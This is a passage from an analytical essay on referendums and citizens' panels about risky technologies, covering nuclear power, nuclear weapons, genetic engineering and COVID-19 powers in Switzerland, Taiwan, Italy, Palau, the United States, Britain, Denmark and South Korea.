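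President Lai Ching-te said that everyone must respect the result, but he left open the possibility of a restart. He said the regulator would first have to write rules for a safety review, and the state utility, Taipower, would have to inspect its plants under those rules. He also set three conditions: safety, a solution for nuclear waste, and public agreement. He did not rule out more advanced reactors in future.

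A yes vote would have led to much the same procedure, because the referendum question left safety to the regulator. Taipower has applied for a restart anyway, and the plant remains shut while it awaits further inspections. A researcher quoted by Nuclear Engineering International after the vote thought the plant could run again in as little as two years if the public broadly agreed.

The losing side could not put the same proposal to voters again for two years, but the November 2026 referendum asked about the nuclear-free policy in general.

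### Switzerland's nine votes

Most countries in the first table voted only once or twice, so their results are hard to separate from the circumstances at the time, but the Swiss have been voting on similar questions for almost fifty years.

| Date | Proposal | Turnout | Yes | Ten years on, or by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1979 | Let people near a planned plant veto it | 50% | 48.8% | Five reactors running |
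| May 1979 | Stricter licensing law | 38% | 68.9% | Law in force |
| September 1984 | Ban further plants | 42% | 45.0% | Temporary ban in force |
| September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 40% | 47.1% | Five reactors running |
| September 1990 | Ban new plants for ten years | 40% | 54.5% | Ban expired on schedule |
| May 2003 | Phase out nuclear power | 50% | 33.7% | Government committed to a gradual exit |
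| May 2003 | Extend the temporary ban | 50% | 41.6% | Government committed to a gradual exit |
| November 2016 | Close reactors after 45 years | 45% | 45.8% | Four reactors running |
| May 2017 | Energy law with a ban on new plants | 43% | 58.2% | Parliament has voted to lift the ban |

The proposal of February 1979 would have required the consent of voters in the host and neighbouring municipalities, and in every canton within 30 kilometres of the plant. It lost by about 45,000 votes. In a survey taken straight afterwards, about 15 per cent of no voters thought they had voted against nuclear power plants (Menzi 2010, *Spaltpilz Atomkraftwerke*). That would be about 145,000 people, more than three times the margin. Their mistake may not have changed the result, because the proposal also needed a majority of the cantons and won only 9 of 23. Some yes voters may also have been confused.

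Three months later the Swiss approved parliament's milder alternative, which required a company to show that the country needed its plant. Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 20. Mai 1979* (1979), the government's official record, gives 982,634 votes for and 444,422 against.

After the 1984 vote, pollsters asked people for their reasons. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, almost half of those who voted against a ban did so because they supported nuclear power, and slightly more thought the country had no alternative. People can therefore vote against closing reactors without having confidence in them.

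In 2011, after Fukushima, the Swiss government and parliament decided not to replace the country's reactors when they closed. Voters confirmed this in 2017, six months after refusing to set a closing date for the existing plants. The two votes let the old reactors run for as long as they were safe but allowed no new ones.

Parliament has since changed its mind, and in June 2026 it backed a government proposal to allow new plants (Swissinfo, *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power*, 2026). The government had made the proposal in response to a popular initiative, "Stop the Blackout". Swiss citizens can force a referendum on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures. Opponents submitted more than 131,800 in October, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026).

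The campaign is mostly about winter, when Switzerland has to import electricity. In the winter of 2025–26, the shortfall was about 6.8 terawatt-hours, a fifth of what the country used. Supporters of new reactors say solar power is too unreliable to fill the gap, especially once the old plants close. Opponents reply that money spent on reactors cannot go into renewable energy, and that later generations would inherit the waste.

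The vote will take place on 28 February 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* lists the People's Party, the Radical-Liberals and business representatives on one side, and the Social Democrats, Greens, Green Liberals and part of the Centre Party on the other. Even if the ban is lifted, no company could start building straight away. Before 2017, citizens could demand a referendum on the licence for each new plant, and that right would matter again.

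### Do voters always say no?

In 12 of the 21 national votes, the majority took the side more favourable to nuclear power, and in seven it took the less favourable side. The other two, Sweden's vote and the Swiss vote on the licensing law of 1979, are hard to classify. These results contradict the claim, sometimes made by people who distrust referendums, that frightened voters will always reject nuclear power.

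Voters may prefer to leave things as they are. Six of the twelve pro-nuclear majorities came from Swiss voters rejecting popular initiatives, and the Swiss reject about nine in ten of all initiatives. The same caution could explain why Lithuanians voted by a large majority in 2008 to keep an old plant open but voted in 2012 against building a new one. It does not explain Kazakhstan or Bulgaria, where majorities voted to build a new plant, or Italy, where voters struck down existing laws.

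### The effect of accidents

Italy gives the best evidence that nuclear accidents influence votes. The Socialists and Communists had long supported nuclear power, but after Chernobyl both parties backed the campaign against it, according to the Environment & Society Portal. The Christian Democrats, who led the government, feared losing votes and told their supporters to follow their consciences. In November 1987, about 81 per cent voted to repeal the main rule in question. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned to bring nuclear power back, but in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 per cent voted against it.

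The pattern is weaker across all the countries. Of the 19 votes that can be classified, six took place within five years after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima. Four of those six went against nuclear power, compared with three of the other 13. If accidents made no difference, at least four of the seven anti-nuclear results would fall among those six votes by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The five-year limit also makes the pattern look stronger, because a six-year limit would add the Swiss votes of 1984 and 2016, both of which went in favour of nuclear power.

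The Swiss results suggest that fear rises after an accident and then fades, although the proposals differed and support rose only two percentage points after Chernobyl. Support for the most far-reaching anti-nuclear proposal on the ballot was 45 per cent in 1984, 47 per cent in 1990 (four years after Chernobyl), 34 per cent in 2003 and 46 per cent in 2016 (five years after Fukushima). Austria rejected its reactor before the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

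Accidents may have influenced politicians more than voters. Three Mile Island led Sweden to hold its referendum. Chernobyl changed the position of two big Italian parties before the country voted, and it ended Austria's debate over nuclear power without another referendum.

### Wording, timing and thresholds

In both 1990 and 2003, the Swiss voted on a temporary ban and a full phase-out on the same day. The temporary ban got 7 percentage points more support than the phase-out in 1990, enough for it to pass while the phase-out failed, and 8 points more in 2003. The same people voted on both proposals with the same accidents in mind, so the difference must come from the proposals.

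This is a good reason to ask who chooses the question, but it doesn't mean that voters are easy to manipulate. A sensible person could support a pause and oppose a permanent exit, or the reverse, because they are different policies. To show that wording alone changes votes, a government would have to offer voters two descriptions of the same policy, and none has done that in a real referendum. Sweden came closest with Lines 1 and 2, but party loyalty probably explains the difference in their votes.

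Wording had a clearer effect on how politicians used the results. Certifico's *I referendum abrogativi nucleare del 1987* (2022) points out that none of the three questions Italians voted on in 1987 asked whether to close the country's nuclear plants. They concerned the government's power to choose sites when local authorities could not agree, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the national electricity company's involvement in reactors abroad. Between 12 and 13 per cent of the ballots were blank or spoiled. *L’ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano*, a historical article, notes that some politicians and some of the public nevertheless took the result as a decision to abandon nuclear power. By 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors.

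Majorities voted in favour of nuclear power in Lithuania in 2008, Bulgaria in 2013 and Taiwan in 2025, but each vote missed the threshold it needed to take effect. Lithuania required a turnout of 50 per cent and got 48.2 per cent. Its parliamentary election on the same day had almost the same turnout, but that result was valid. A valid referendum would probably not have saved the Ignalina plant, because Lithuania had promised on joining the European Union to close it. In Bulgaria, a binding result needed a turnout as high as at the previous general election, about 60 per cent, and only 20 per cent voted.

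Switzerland's temporary ban of 1990 and its ban of 2017 would both have failed if the country had required half the electorate to vote, as Italy does. Taiwan requires yes votes from at least 25 per cent of the electorate. The 1990 ban would have failed under that rule too, since only about 22 per cent of the electorate voted for it, while the 2017 law received almost exactly 25 per cent. However, both campaigns might have worked harder to raise turnout if the rules had been different.

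The date of a referendum can decide whether a proposal reaches the required threshold. In Taiwan, turnout was 55 and 63 per cent when referendums were held on the same day as local elections, and 41 and 30 per cent when they were not. After the government lost the 2018 vote, the ruling party changed the law to hold referendums and elections on separate days. In Italy, other questions on the ballot may have raised turnout for the 2011 nuclear referendum. Two were about water privatisation and one was about Berlusconi's protection from prosecution. These were the first Italian referendums since 1995 to reach the required turnout, and nobody can say how many people would have voted on the nuclear question alone.

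### How long the results lasted

Most of the results were still in force ten years later, but few ended the debate. Austria nearly voted again after seven years. An Italian government tried to bring back nuclear power about twenty years after the country's first vote, and another approved a bill to do so in 2025. Swiss voters will reconsider their 2017 decision less than ten years after making it. Sweden gradually abandoned its phase-out over three decades, as successive parliaments postponed or weakened it.

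Votes against building a reactor have been easier to carry out than votes in favour. A vote against requires no action from the government or the industry, but a new plant needs someone to pay for it, a regulator to approve it, and several governments in a row to keep supporting it. In 2018 Taiwan's government repealed its deadline for closing reactors, as voters had asked, but then let every reactor close. In Bulgaria, turnout was just high enough to oblige parliament to debate the new plant, and parliament rejected it.

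A vote against nuclear power may also last because the country loses what it would need to reverse the decision. A country that closes its reactors loses the engineers who ran them, and a company that has seen a finished plant go unused will hesitate to pay for another. Zwentendorf could still have opened in 1985 because its owners had maintained it for years.

These reversals can be seen as a weakness or a strength. A company planning a reactor meant to run for 60 years needs more assurance than any of these votes provided. But voters who approved a plant and then learned something alarming about it would want to be able to change their minds, even if closing the plant was expensive.

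### Too few votes, and not a random sample

Switzerland and Taiwan account for 13 of the 21 votes. The United States, France, China, Russia and Japan, which have the most reactors or have had some of the worst accidents, have never held a national referendum on nuclear power. South Korea has not held one either, but in 2017 it asked a citizens' panel whether to finish building two reactors.

Those who called these votes also usually had a reason connected with the likely result. Governments tend to call a referendum when they expect to win. Kazakhstan's government had already come out in favour of a plant, and the authorities detained several opponents before the vote, so the 71 per cent vote in favour is poor evidence of what people would have decided after an open debate. Campaigners who collect signatures to force a vote have the opposite motive and will try hardest when the public is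 angry with the government. The votes could therefore make the public look either more or less favourable to nuclear power than it was.

The record of referendums leaves out votes that were proposed but never held. In 1995, more than a third of Slovenia's members of parliament called for a referendum on closing the Krško plant. Some withdrew their signatures under pressure, and the vote did not happen. Slovenia later called a referendum for November 2024 on building a new reactor, but parliament cancelled it a month beforehand. Rehmet lists five attempts to force votes in German states. The authorities ruled out four of them, mostly because nuclear power was a federal matter. Taiwan's government announced a referendum on the Lungmen plant in 2013, then mothballed the plant the following year without holding the vote.

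The votes can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as that the public always rejects nuclear power, because one counterexample is enough. They are much less useful for predicting the next result. In Austria, a country of seven and a half million, the result would have been reversed if 15,000 people had voted the other way, and historians would now be explaining why Austrians trusted nuclear power.

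## Votes on nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and epidemics

Few electorates have voted on dangerous technologies other than nuclear power. Most of these other votes took place in Switzerland, the United States and Palau, a small Pacific republic. They concerned nuclear weapons, genetically modified organisms and government powers in an epidemic.

### Switzerland's votes on acquiring nuclear weapons

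In 1957, a study commission advised the Swiss government to prepare to acquire nuclear weapons for its army. In May 1958, peace campaigners decided to start a popular initiative to ban the manufacture, import, transit, storage and use of nuclear weapons on Swiss territory. That July, the government issued a statement that many people took as a decision to acquire the weapons. But in August it said it had only decided to keep examining the question. The campaigners began collecting signatures in October.

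*Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (Bolliger 2010) describes the campaign over a proposed Swiss ban on nuclear weapons. The government argued that the weapons would deter an attacker, and that using them would put the Swiss population in little more danger than a conventional war would. Supporters of the ban said that defending Switzerland with nuclear weapons would be collective suicide, and that a small country with a bomb would become a target. Opponents said a ban was premature because engineers would soon be able to build small, "clean" bombs.

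On 1 April 1962, Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons by 537,138 votes to 286,895 (Swiss Federal Council, 1962). Only four cantons, all French- or Italian-speaking, voted for it. Support was below 20 per cent in parts of German-speaking central Switzerland.

The Social Democrats had been divided over the ban, so they started a milder initiative that would have let the army have nuclear weapons only if voters first approved them in a referendum. Bolliger's *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament* (2010) shows both sides using arguments that are still common. The Social Democrats said it made no sense to let citizens vote on minor matters but not on this one, and complained that politicians often followed army leaders and experts uncritically. Opponents replied that the public could not decide quickly enough in military matters, and that nobody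 could inform voters fully without giving away secrets.

On 26 May 1963, 62 per cent voted against the proposal, which would have let voters decide for themselves. The cantons voted much as they had in 1962, so many people were probably expressing a view about nuclear weapons, not about who should decide. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that voters were content to leave the matter to parliament. It also denied a say to the 38 per cent who wanted one.

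Switzerland never acquired nuclear weapons. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, ratified it in 1977 and closed its last military planning group on the subject in 1988. Voters had refused to rule the weapons out but had not voted to acquire them, so later governments were free to give up the plan.

### The American nuclear freeze ballots

In 1980, Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea became known as the nuclear freeze, and within two years campaigners had put it on ballots across the country. Wisconsin voted first, in September 1982, with 76 per cent in favour (Ballotpedia, *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*). Nine more states voted in November, and only Arizona rejected the freeze,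 by 59 per cent to 41. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the votes covered ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, with about a third of the American electorate.

None of these votes could impose a freeze, because states and cities do not control American defence policy. California's Proposition 12 only required the governor to write to the president and other officials, urging them to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union. In Kearney, Nebraska, where the freeze measure passed with 50.4 per cent of the vote, the city clerk was responsible for writing.

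The Reagan administration campaigned hard against the proposed nuclear weapons freeze. Reagan said it would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". He later claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. In his home state of California, the measure passed by only 52.3 per cent to 47.7 (*Nuclear Weapons. Initiative Statute*, 1982).

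Some supporters saw the freeze as a judgement on the experts. In *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, Jagoda (1982) asked Brian Coyne, who ran Nebraska's campaign, whether nuclear policy should be left to specialists. Coyne replied that they had been in charge for 37 years, and that the world now had 50,000 nuclear weapons. His complaint about the arms race is fair, but the specialists could reply that there had been no nuclear war in that time.

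The voters had approved a nuclear freeze only as a general idea. *The Nuclear Freeze*, in a 1985 National Academies study of arms control, notes that nobody had written an authoritative, detailed version. One difficulty was aircraft that can carry both nuclear and conventional bombs. Some specialists who doubted that a full freeze was practical supported it anyway, to push Reagan into negotiating.

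The nuclear freeze campaign had more effect on what Congress debated than on what the government did. In August 1982, the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983, it passed one by 278 to 149, but with so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. The Senate voted 58 to 40 that October to set the idea aside. The referendums may have persuaded some members, but Democrats had also gained many House seats in the 1982 elections, which were held during a recession. The Democrats included the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

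Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, thinks the campaign achieved more. He points out that Reagan began to say publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and later signed major arms reductions with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan first used those words in April 1982, months before any state voted on the freeze, so the ballots cannot have caused that change. The wider movement might have, since its resolution had reached Congress in March. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, finds that historians of Reagan tend to neglect the movement, while many accounts of the movement come from its former members. Gorbachev also had his own reasons for wanting arms reductions, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the freeze campaign.

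### Palau's eight votes on one treaty

After the Second World War, the United States administered Palau on behalf of the United Nations. Palauans knew that American nuclear tests had harmed people in the nearby Marshall Islands. In 1979, they approved a constitution that banned the use, testing, storage and disposal of nuclear weapons on their territory unless 75 per cent of votes cast in a referendum allowed it.

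The United States then negotiated the Compact of Free Association, a treaty that offered Palau self-government and an estimated $478 million over 15 years, or about $34,000 for each of its 14,000 people. In return, the United States would control Palau's defence and could send ships and aircraft there without saying whether they carried nuclear weapons (GAO's *U.S. Trust Territory* (1989)). Palau's Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that this right of transit needed the 75 per cent majority.

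Palauans voted on the compact eight times:

| Vote | Yes, as a share of valid votes | Majority applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | 62% | 75% | Fell short |
| 1984 | 67% | 75% | Fell short |
| February 1986 | 72% | 75% | Court ruled that it fell short |
| December 1986 | 66% | 75% | Fell short |
| June 1987 | 68% | 75% | Fell short |
| August 1987 | 73% | Simple majority | Court annulled the lower threshold |
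| February 1990 | 61% | 75% | Fell short |
| November 1993 | 68% | Simple majority | Passed |

In February 1986, the compact would have passed if about 200 no voters had voted yes. The compact covered so much that these figures reveal little about views on nuclear weapons alone. Some opponents objected mainly to the amount of money or to the American right to use Palauan land. In 1983, voters also answered a separate question about the provisions on nuclear and other harmful substances, and only 53 per cent said yes, according to a court judgment circulated by the United Nations. Many people apparently wanted the rest of the compact more than its nuclear provisions.

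The government campaigned unfairly. Cultural Survival's *Banning Nuclear Weapons*, written by an observer of the December 1986 vote who sympathised with the compact's opponents, quotes a minister's memorandum telling civil servants that they were expected "to vigorously campaign for the Compact". Schools closed so that teachers could campaign for it too.

The pressure grew after the June 1987 vote failed. The government said it was short of money and sent more than 900 of its roughly 1,350 employees home without pay. Hundreds of them marched to the legislature, and some stayed for almost three months, demanding that legislators find the money or make the compact easier to approve. According to GAO, 11 of the 16 members of the lower house opposed the compact. Yet the house passed a bill for a referendum to suspend the nuclear ban for the compact. Six members voted for the bill, two voted against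 it, and three abstained, which counted as voting in favour. The other five were absent, including one who was being treated for injuries from a fire that had destroyed his house.

In August 1987, 73 per cent of voters approved the change to the constitution, and the same percentage approved the compact later that month. A group of women challenged the process in court. Someone murdered the father of an activist who was helping them, and the women withdrew their case. When they revived it the next year, the court ruled that the legislature had not passed the bill properly and annulled the constitutional change.

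United Nations observers found the August vote on the compact fair, with secret ballots and no sign of malpractice. That may have been true at the polling stations, but most of the intimidation was aimed at the legislators who set the rules and the citizens who asked a court to enforce them, so the observers would not have seen it by watching people vote.

Palau's constitution required 75 per cent of the vote to override the nuclear ban, but only a simple majority, including majorities in three-quarters of the 16 states, to amend the constitution itself. The compact's supporters eventually made legal use of this difference. Shuster (1993), in *Micronesia in Review*, describes how supporters of a later president collected about 3,300 signatures for an amendment. The president tried to hold the vote by executive order in July 1992, but a court stopped him because only the legislature could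 set the procedure. The legislature then chose November, and voters approved the amendment. A year later the compact passed with a smaller percentage than it had received in February 1986, and it took effect in October 1994.

Palau's compact passed because the required majority fell. Repeated votes kept the question open and wore down some opponents, but support never reached 75 per cent. A supermajority rule gives little protection if a smaller majority can repeal it. Repetition alone would matter more if the results were independent, since a proposal with a one-in-five chance of passing each time would then have about an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. In Palau, much the same people voted each time. A compulsory wait between votes, like Taiwan's two years, would also have helped the opponents, who had to raise money and find volunteers for five campaigns in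 the 19 months from February 1986.

Palau's old rule also had a drawback. Most voters supported the compact in every referendum, but for ten years a minority kept them from the self-government and money it offered.

### Gene technology in Switzerland

In June 1998, the Swiss voted on an initiative to ban genetically modified animals, any release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. The ban on animals would have covered the mice that medical researchers use to study cancer and other diseases. Scientists marched against the initiative in Zurich and Geneva, and the drug industry paid for a large campaign to defeat it. About 67 per cent of voters and every canton rejected it. Parliament had promised a stricter law on gene technology, which took effect in 2004.

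In November 2005, the Swiss voted on a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops and keeping modified farm animals. The government and parliament recommended rejecting it, but about 56 per cent of voters and every canton approved it. The moratorium did not cover medical research. According to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, it also does not apply to field trials or to imported food and animal feed.

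The most likely reason for the different results is that voters valued gene technology more in medicine than in farming. A new drug might save their lives, while modified maize offered most shoppers no obvious benefit. But the 2005 proposal was also temporary, and in the Swiss nuclear votes a pause had won 7 or 8 percentage points more support than a phase-out. Support for limits on gene technology rose by about 22 points between 1998 and 2005, so the shorter duration probably does not explain the whole increase. Opinion may also have changed between the votes.

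Voters were told the moratorium would last five years. In its first years the government funded a national research programme, which reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the modified plants it studied. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and has done so several times since. The June 2025 extension runs to the end of 2030, when the moratorium will have lasted 25 years. Citizens could have forced a referendum on an extension, but nobody has.

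The latest extension came partly because a separate law for newer methods such as CRISPR was not ready. The government wants this law because these methods can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. Swissinfo reported that the lower house voted by 153 to 42 to avoid a legal gap. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved looser rules for plants bred with these methods. In *New breeding methods* (2026), scienceindustries, the Swiss chemical and drug industry's association, immediately called for Switzerland to relax its own rules.

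Opponents of gene technology had hoped to put the question to voters again with a food protection initiative, but it failed that same month for lack of valid signatures. Its organisers say at least 5,000 signatures disappeared during an official recount, and have announced a criminal complaint against persons unknown (Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026)). Any further vote may therefore be on a law that parliament has written.

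### Mosquitoes in the Florida Keys

The British company Oxitec wanted to test genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small neighbourhood near Key West in Florida. It planned to release males of *Aedes aegypti*, a species that spreads dengue and Zika. Male mosquitoes do not bite, and these carried a gene that would kill most of their offspring before adulthood. In August 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that the trial would not significantly affect the environment. The local mosquito control district, which has an elected board, still had to agree. It arranged two advisory votes for 8 November.

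Across Monroe County, which includes all the Keys, about 58 per cent of voters supported a trial somewhere in the county. In Key Haven, about 65 per cent opposed a trial in their own neighbourhood. The results are consistent, since most of the county's voters lived miles from the proposed site and could benefit from fewer mosquitoes without being the first to live with the experiment. The all-affected principle does not settle which group should have prevailed, because the whole county stood to gain if the trial worked, but any early mistake would have affected Key Haven most.

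The board followed both results later that month by agreeing to a trial, but not in Key Haven. The Environmental Protection Agency took over responsibility for the mosquitoes in 2017, and Oxitec replaced its first mosquito with a version in which only the female offspring die. The agency approved a trial of the new version in May 2020, and the state and the board approved it that summer. In spring 2021, Oxitec began releasing mosquitoes on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key. Nobody held another public vote on the new mosquito, or a separate one on those islands.

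These votes were advisory, like the freeze ballots, but they had a more direct effect. The mosquito board controlled the decision and its members were elected by the same voters, whereas nobody had to act on a governor's letter to Washington. The board could also easily satisfy Key Haven's residents by moving the trial, which would not have been possible if the whole county had faced the same danger. An organism designed to spread by itself would have reached Key Haven wherever the company released it.

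### Switzerland's votes on COVID-19 powers

In 2013, 60 per cent of Swiss voters approved an Epidemics Act that set out what the government could do in a serious outbreak. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the government used that act and its emergency powers under the constitution to close schools, shops and restaurants. Some of its emergency orders could last only six months without a new legal basis, so in September parliament passed the Covid-19 Act. Parliament declared the act urgent, which let it take effect at once.

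Swiss citizens can use their right to challenge a new law even when parliament has declared it urgent. The law stays in force during the campaign, but it lapses a year after parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then. Opponents of the Covid-19 Act collected enough signatures three times:

- In June 2021, 60 per cent voted to keep the original act, which included financial aid for businesses and workers.
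- In November 2021, 62 per cent approved changes to it, including the legal basis for a certificate showing that someone was vaccinated, recovered or had tested negative. Restaurants were then required to check these certificates, and turnout was unusually high at about 66 per cent.
- In June 2023, 62 per cent approved keeping some of the powers until mid-2024, although the government had already lifted nearly all restrictions. Turnout was about 43 per cent.

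These votes partly answer the argument that referendums are too slow for emergencies, which opponents of the 1963 initiative had made about war. The government acted within days, and voters later decided whether it could keep its powers. While using those powers, officials knew they might have to defend them in a campaign.

The Swiss votes on the Covid-19 Act covered only part of the government's pandemic policy. The closures of 2020 rested mostly on the Epidemics Act and the constitution, so a no in June 2021 would not have been a judgment against them. It would have ended the aid provided under the Covid-19 Act, which the government stressed in its campaign. A voter who disliked the restrictions but needed the money could not express both positions on the ballot. By the June 2023 vote, a no would have changed little in daily life.

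A vote after the event also works only for decisions that can be undone, such as a certificate scheme. The closer comparison for an irreversible danger is the 2013 vote, in which the Swiss decided what powers their government should have in an epidemic before they knew which one would come.

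## What citizens' panels and public consultations achieved

Some governments have asked a small group of residents to study a danger rather than holding a vote. In one of the earliest cases, a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed recombinant DNA research in 1976.

### The Cambridge review board

In February 1976, Harvard put a small notice in a local newspaper about a meeting on its plan to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. But some Harvard scientists thought the recombinant DNA work was unsafe and invited a city councillor to hear the university's internal debate. As Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan from a newspaper story that June and called public hearings.

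The NIH guidelines, released the same month, ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory. In July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists critical of the research. The council also voted to create a review board.

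The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members himself and explained his reasons in a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). He ruled out a board of scientists because it would be hard to find any who had not already taken a side. He also ruled out a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members, because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. His appointees included a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor and a former mayor. One member, the academic Sheldon Krimsky, was aligned with Science for the People, so the board was not completely neutral. It was also not a citizens' panel in the strict sense, because Sullivan did not select the members by lottery.

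The board met for five months and cross-examined experts on both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the dispute. It decided that the ethics of genetic engineering was outside its task, and recommended that P3 research go ahead with safeguards beyond those in the NIH guidelines. Researchers would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory. They would also have to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, check whether the bacteria were living in laboratory workers' guts, and report any unusual illness among them.

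The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also prohibited the most dangerous experiments, created a committee to oversee the others, and set a fine of $200 a day for violations.

Scientists on both sides respected the board's work. The biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself", according to Joseph Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper. The biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, also praised the board, but thought its conditions were strict enough for P4 experiments.

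Some researchers found the rules burdensome. The virologist David Baltimore complained that Cambridge prohibited work that NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere. Harvard's unfinished P3 laboratory, rather than the board, caused part of the delay. The feared epidemics never happened, so the extra safeguards may have prevented nothing. But the board had to decide before anyone knew that, and its conditions let most of the research continue.

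The rules later helped attract industry. When the biotechnology company Biogen was choosing an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge, partly because the city had already debated safety and neighbouring towns had not. A rival company, the Genetics Institute, tried nearby Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up after 200 residents questioned the plan at a meeting. About ninety communities around Boston had passed similar rules by 2024, and the area has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that predictable local rules contributed to this growth. The rules probably mattered less than Harvard and MIT, which Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be near.

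The council accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and by 1979 the oversight committee had lost too many members to operate. Biogen's application prompted the city to revive both.

### Denmark's consensus conferences and Britain's "GM Nation?"

Denmark made such panels a regular part of its politics. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created to assess new technologies, held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and farming. About 15 lay people prepared over two weekends, questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a joint report. Parliament then kept research on genetically modified animals out of a national biotechnology programme. The Board held many more conferences and other countries copied them, but the government withdrew the Board's public funding from 2012. A group of 15 is too small to represent a country, and the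 pressure to agree on one text can hide disagreement.

Britain tried to involve far more people. In the summer of 2003, before deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified crops commercially, the government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?". Anyone could attend one of more than 600 local meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people sent one back. More than half of them said they never wanted to see the crops grown in Britain.

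Most of these people took part because they already cared about the subject. The organisers knew this might happen, so they also recruited 77 people who had shown no particular interest and put them in ten small groups. These participants were much less hostile and more often undecided, but became more cautious as they learned more. An independent evaluation led by the sociologist Tom Horlick-Jones included a national survey, in which opponents of genetically modified food heavily outnumbered supporters but about four in ten people took neither side. The open debate therefore correctly showed which side was larger but exaggerated how strongly the public felt.

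The debate seems to have influenced the government less than field trials did. In October 2003 researchers reported that growing modified beet and oilseed rape was worse for wildlife than growing conventional varieties, while growing modified maize was better. In March 2004 ministers opposed the beet and oilseed rape, approved the maize with conditions, and refused to ban modified crops in general. Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up its plans within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop unprofitable.

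### South Korea's half-built reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to stop the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, the reactors were 28.8 per cent complete and had already cost $1.4 billion. When his decision to halt the work caused an outcry, Moon gave the question to a citizens' panel. The panel's advice had no legal force, but the government said it would follow it. The state nuclear company expected the three-month pause to cost it about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

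The organising committee surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981, or about 30 per cent, were interested in taking part. Organisers usually get a response of about 2 per cent and can seldom expect more than 5, according to *Citizens’ Assemblies* (Barry, 2025), an article for Australian lawyers. The committee then drew 500 of the volunteers at random within groups based on sex, age and opinion of the reactors. Including opinion helped to keep campaigners from being overrepresented. Of the 500 people selected, 471 completed the programme.

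Participants had a month to study. The committee sent them a 70-page book in which each side made its own case, and reversed the order of the two cases in half of the copies. Experts checked the numbers in the book but not the other arguments. Participants could also watch 11 video lectures and put questions to both sides. In mid-October they met for three days, heard presentations and discussed them in groups of nine or ten. Many complained that an hour was too short for so many people to speak, especially as each group also had to agree on questions for the experts.

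In the final survey, 59.5 per cent voted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent to cancel them. But 53.2 per cent wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. Moon accepted both results. He let construction resume and promised not to approve any new reactors.

Just before the three-day forum began, 44.7 per cent of participants wanted to finish the reactors, 30.7 per cent wanted to cancel them, and about a quarter were undecided. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) found that nearly all of the undecided had chosen a side by the end, and that opinion had moved towards finishing the reactors. The forum does not appear to have changed the outcome, however, because supporters already made up 59 per cent of those with an opinion, and the undecided split in about the same proportion.

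Critics have argued that the order of the presentations swayed the participants. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, found that many written comments in the final survey demanded that the government protect or compensate people living near the plants. The subject had hardly come up during the month, apart from about five seconds in one video lecture. But just before the survey, the campaign to cancel the reactors had given a presentation describing the suffering of people near other plants. Kim and Yim concluded that participants gave too much weight to what they had heard last.

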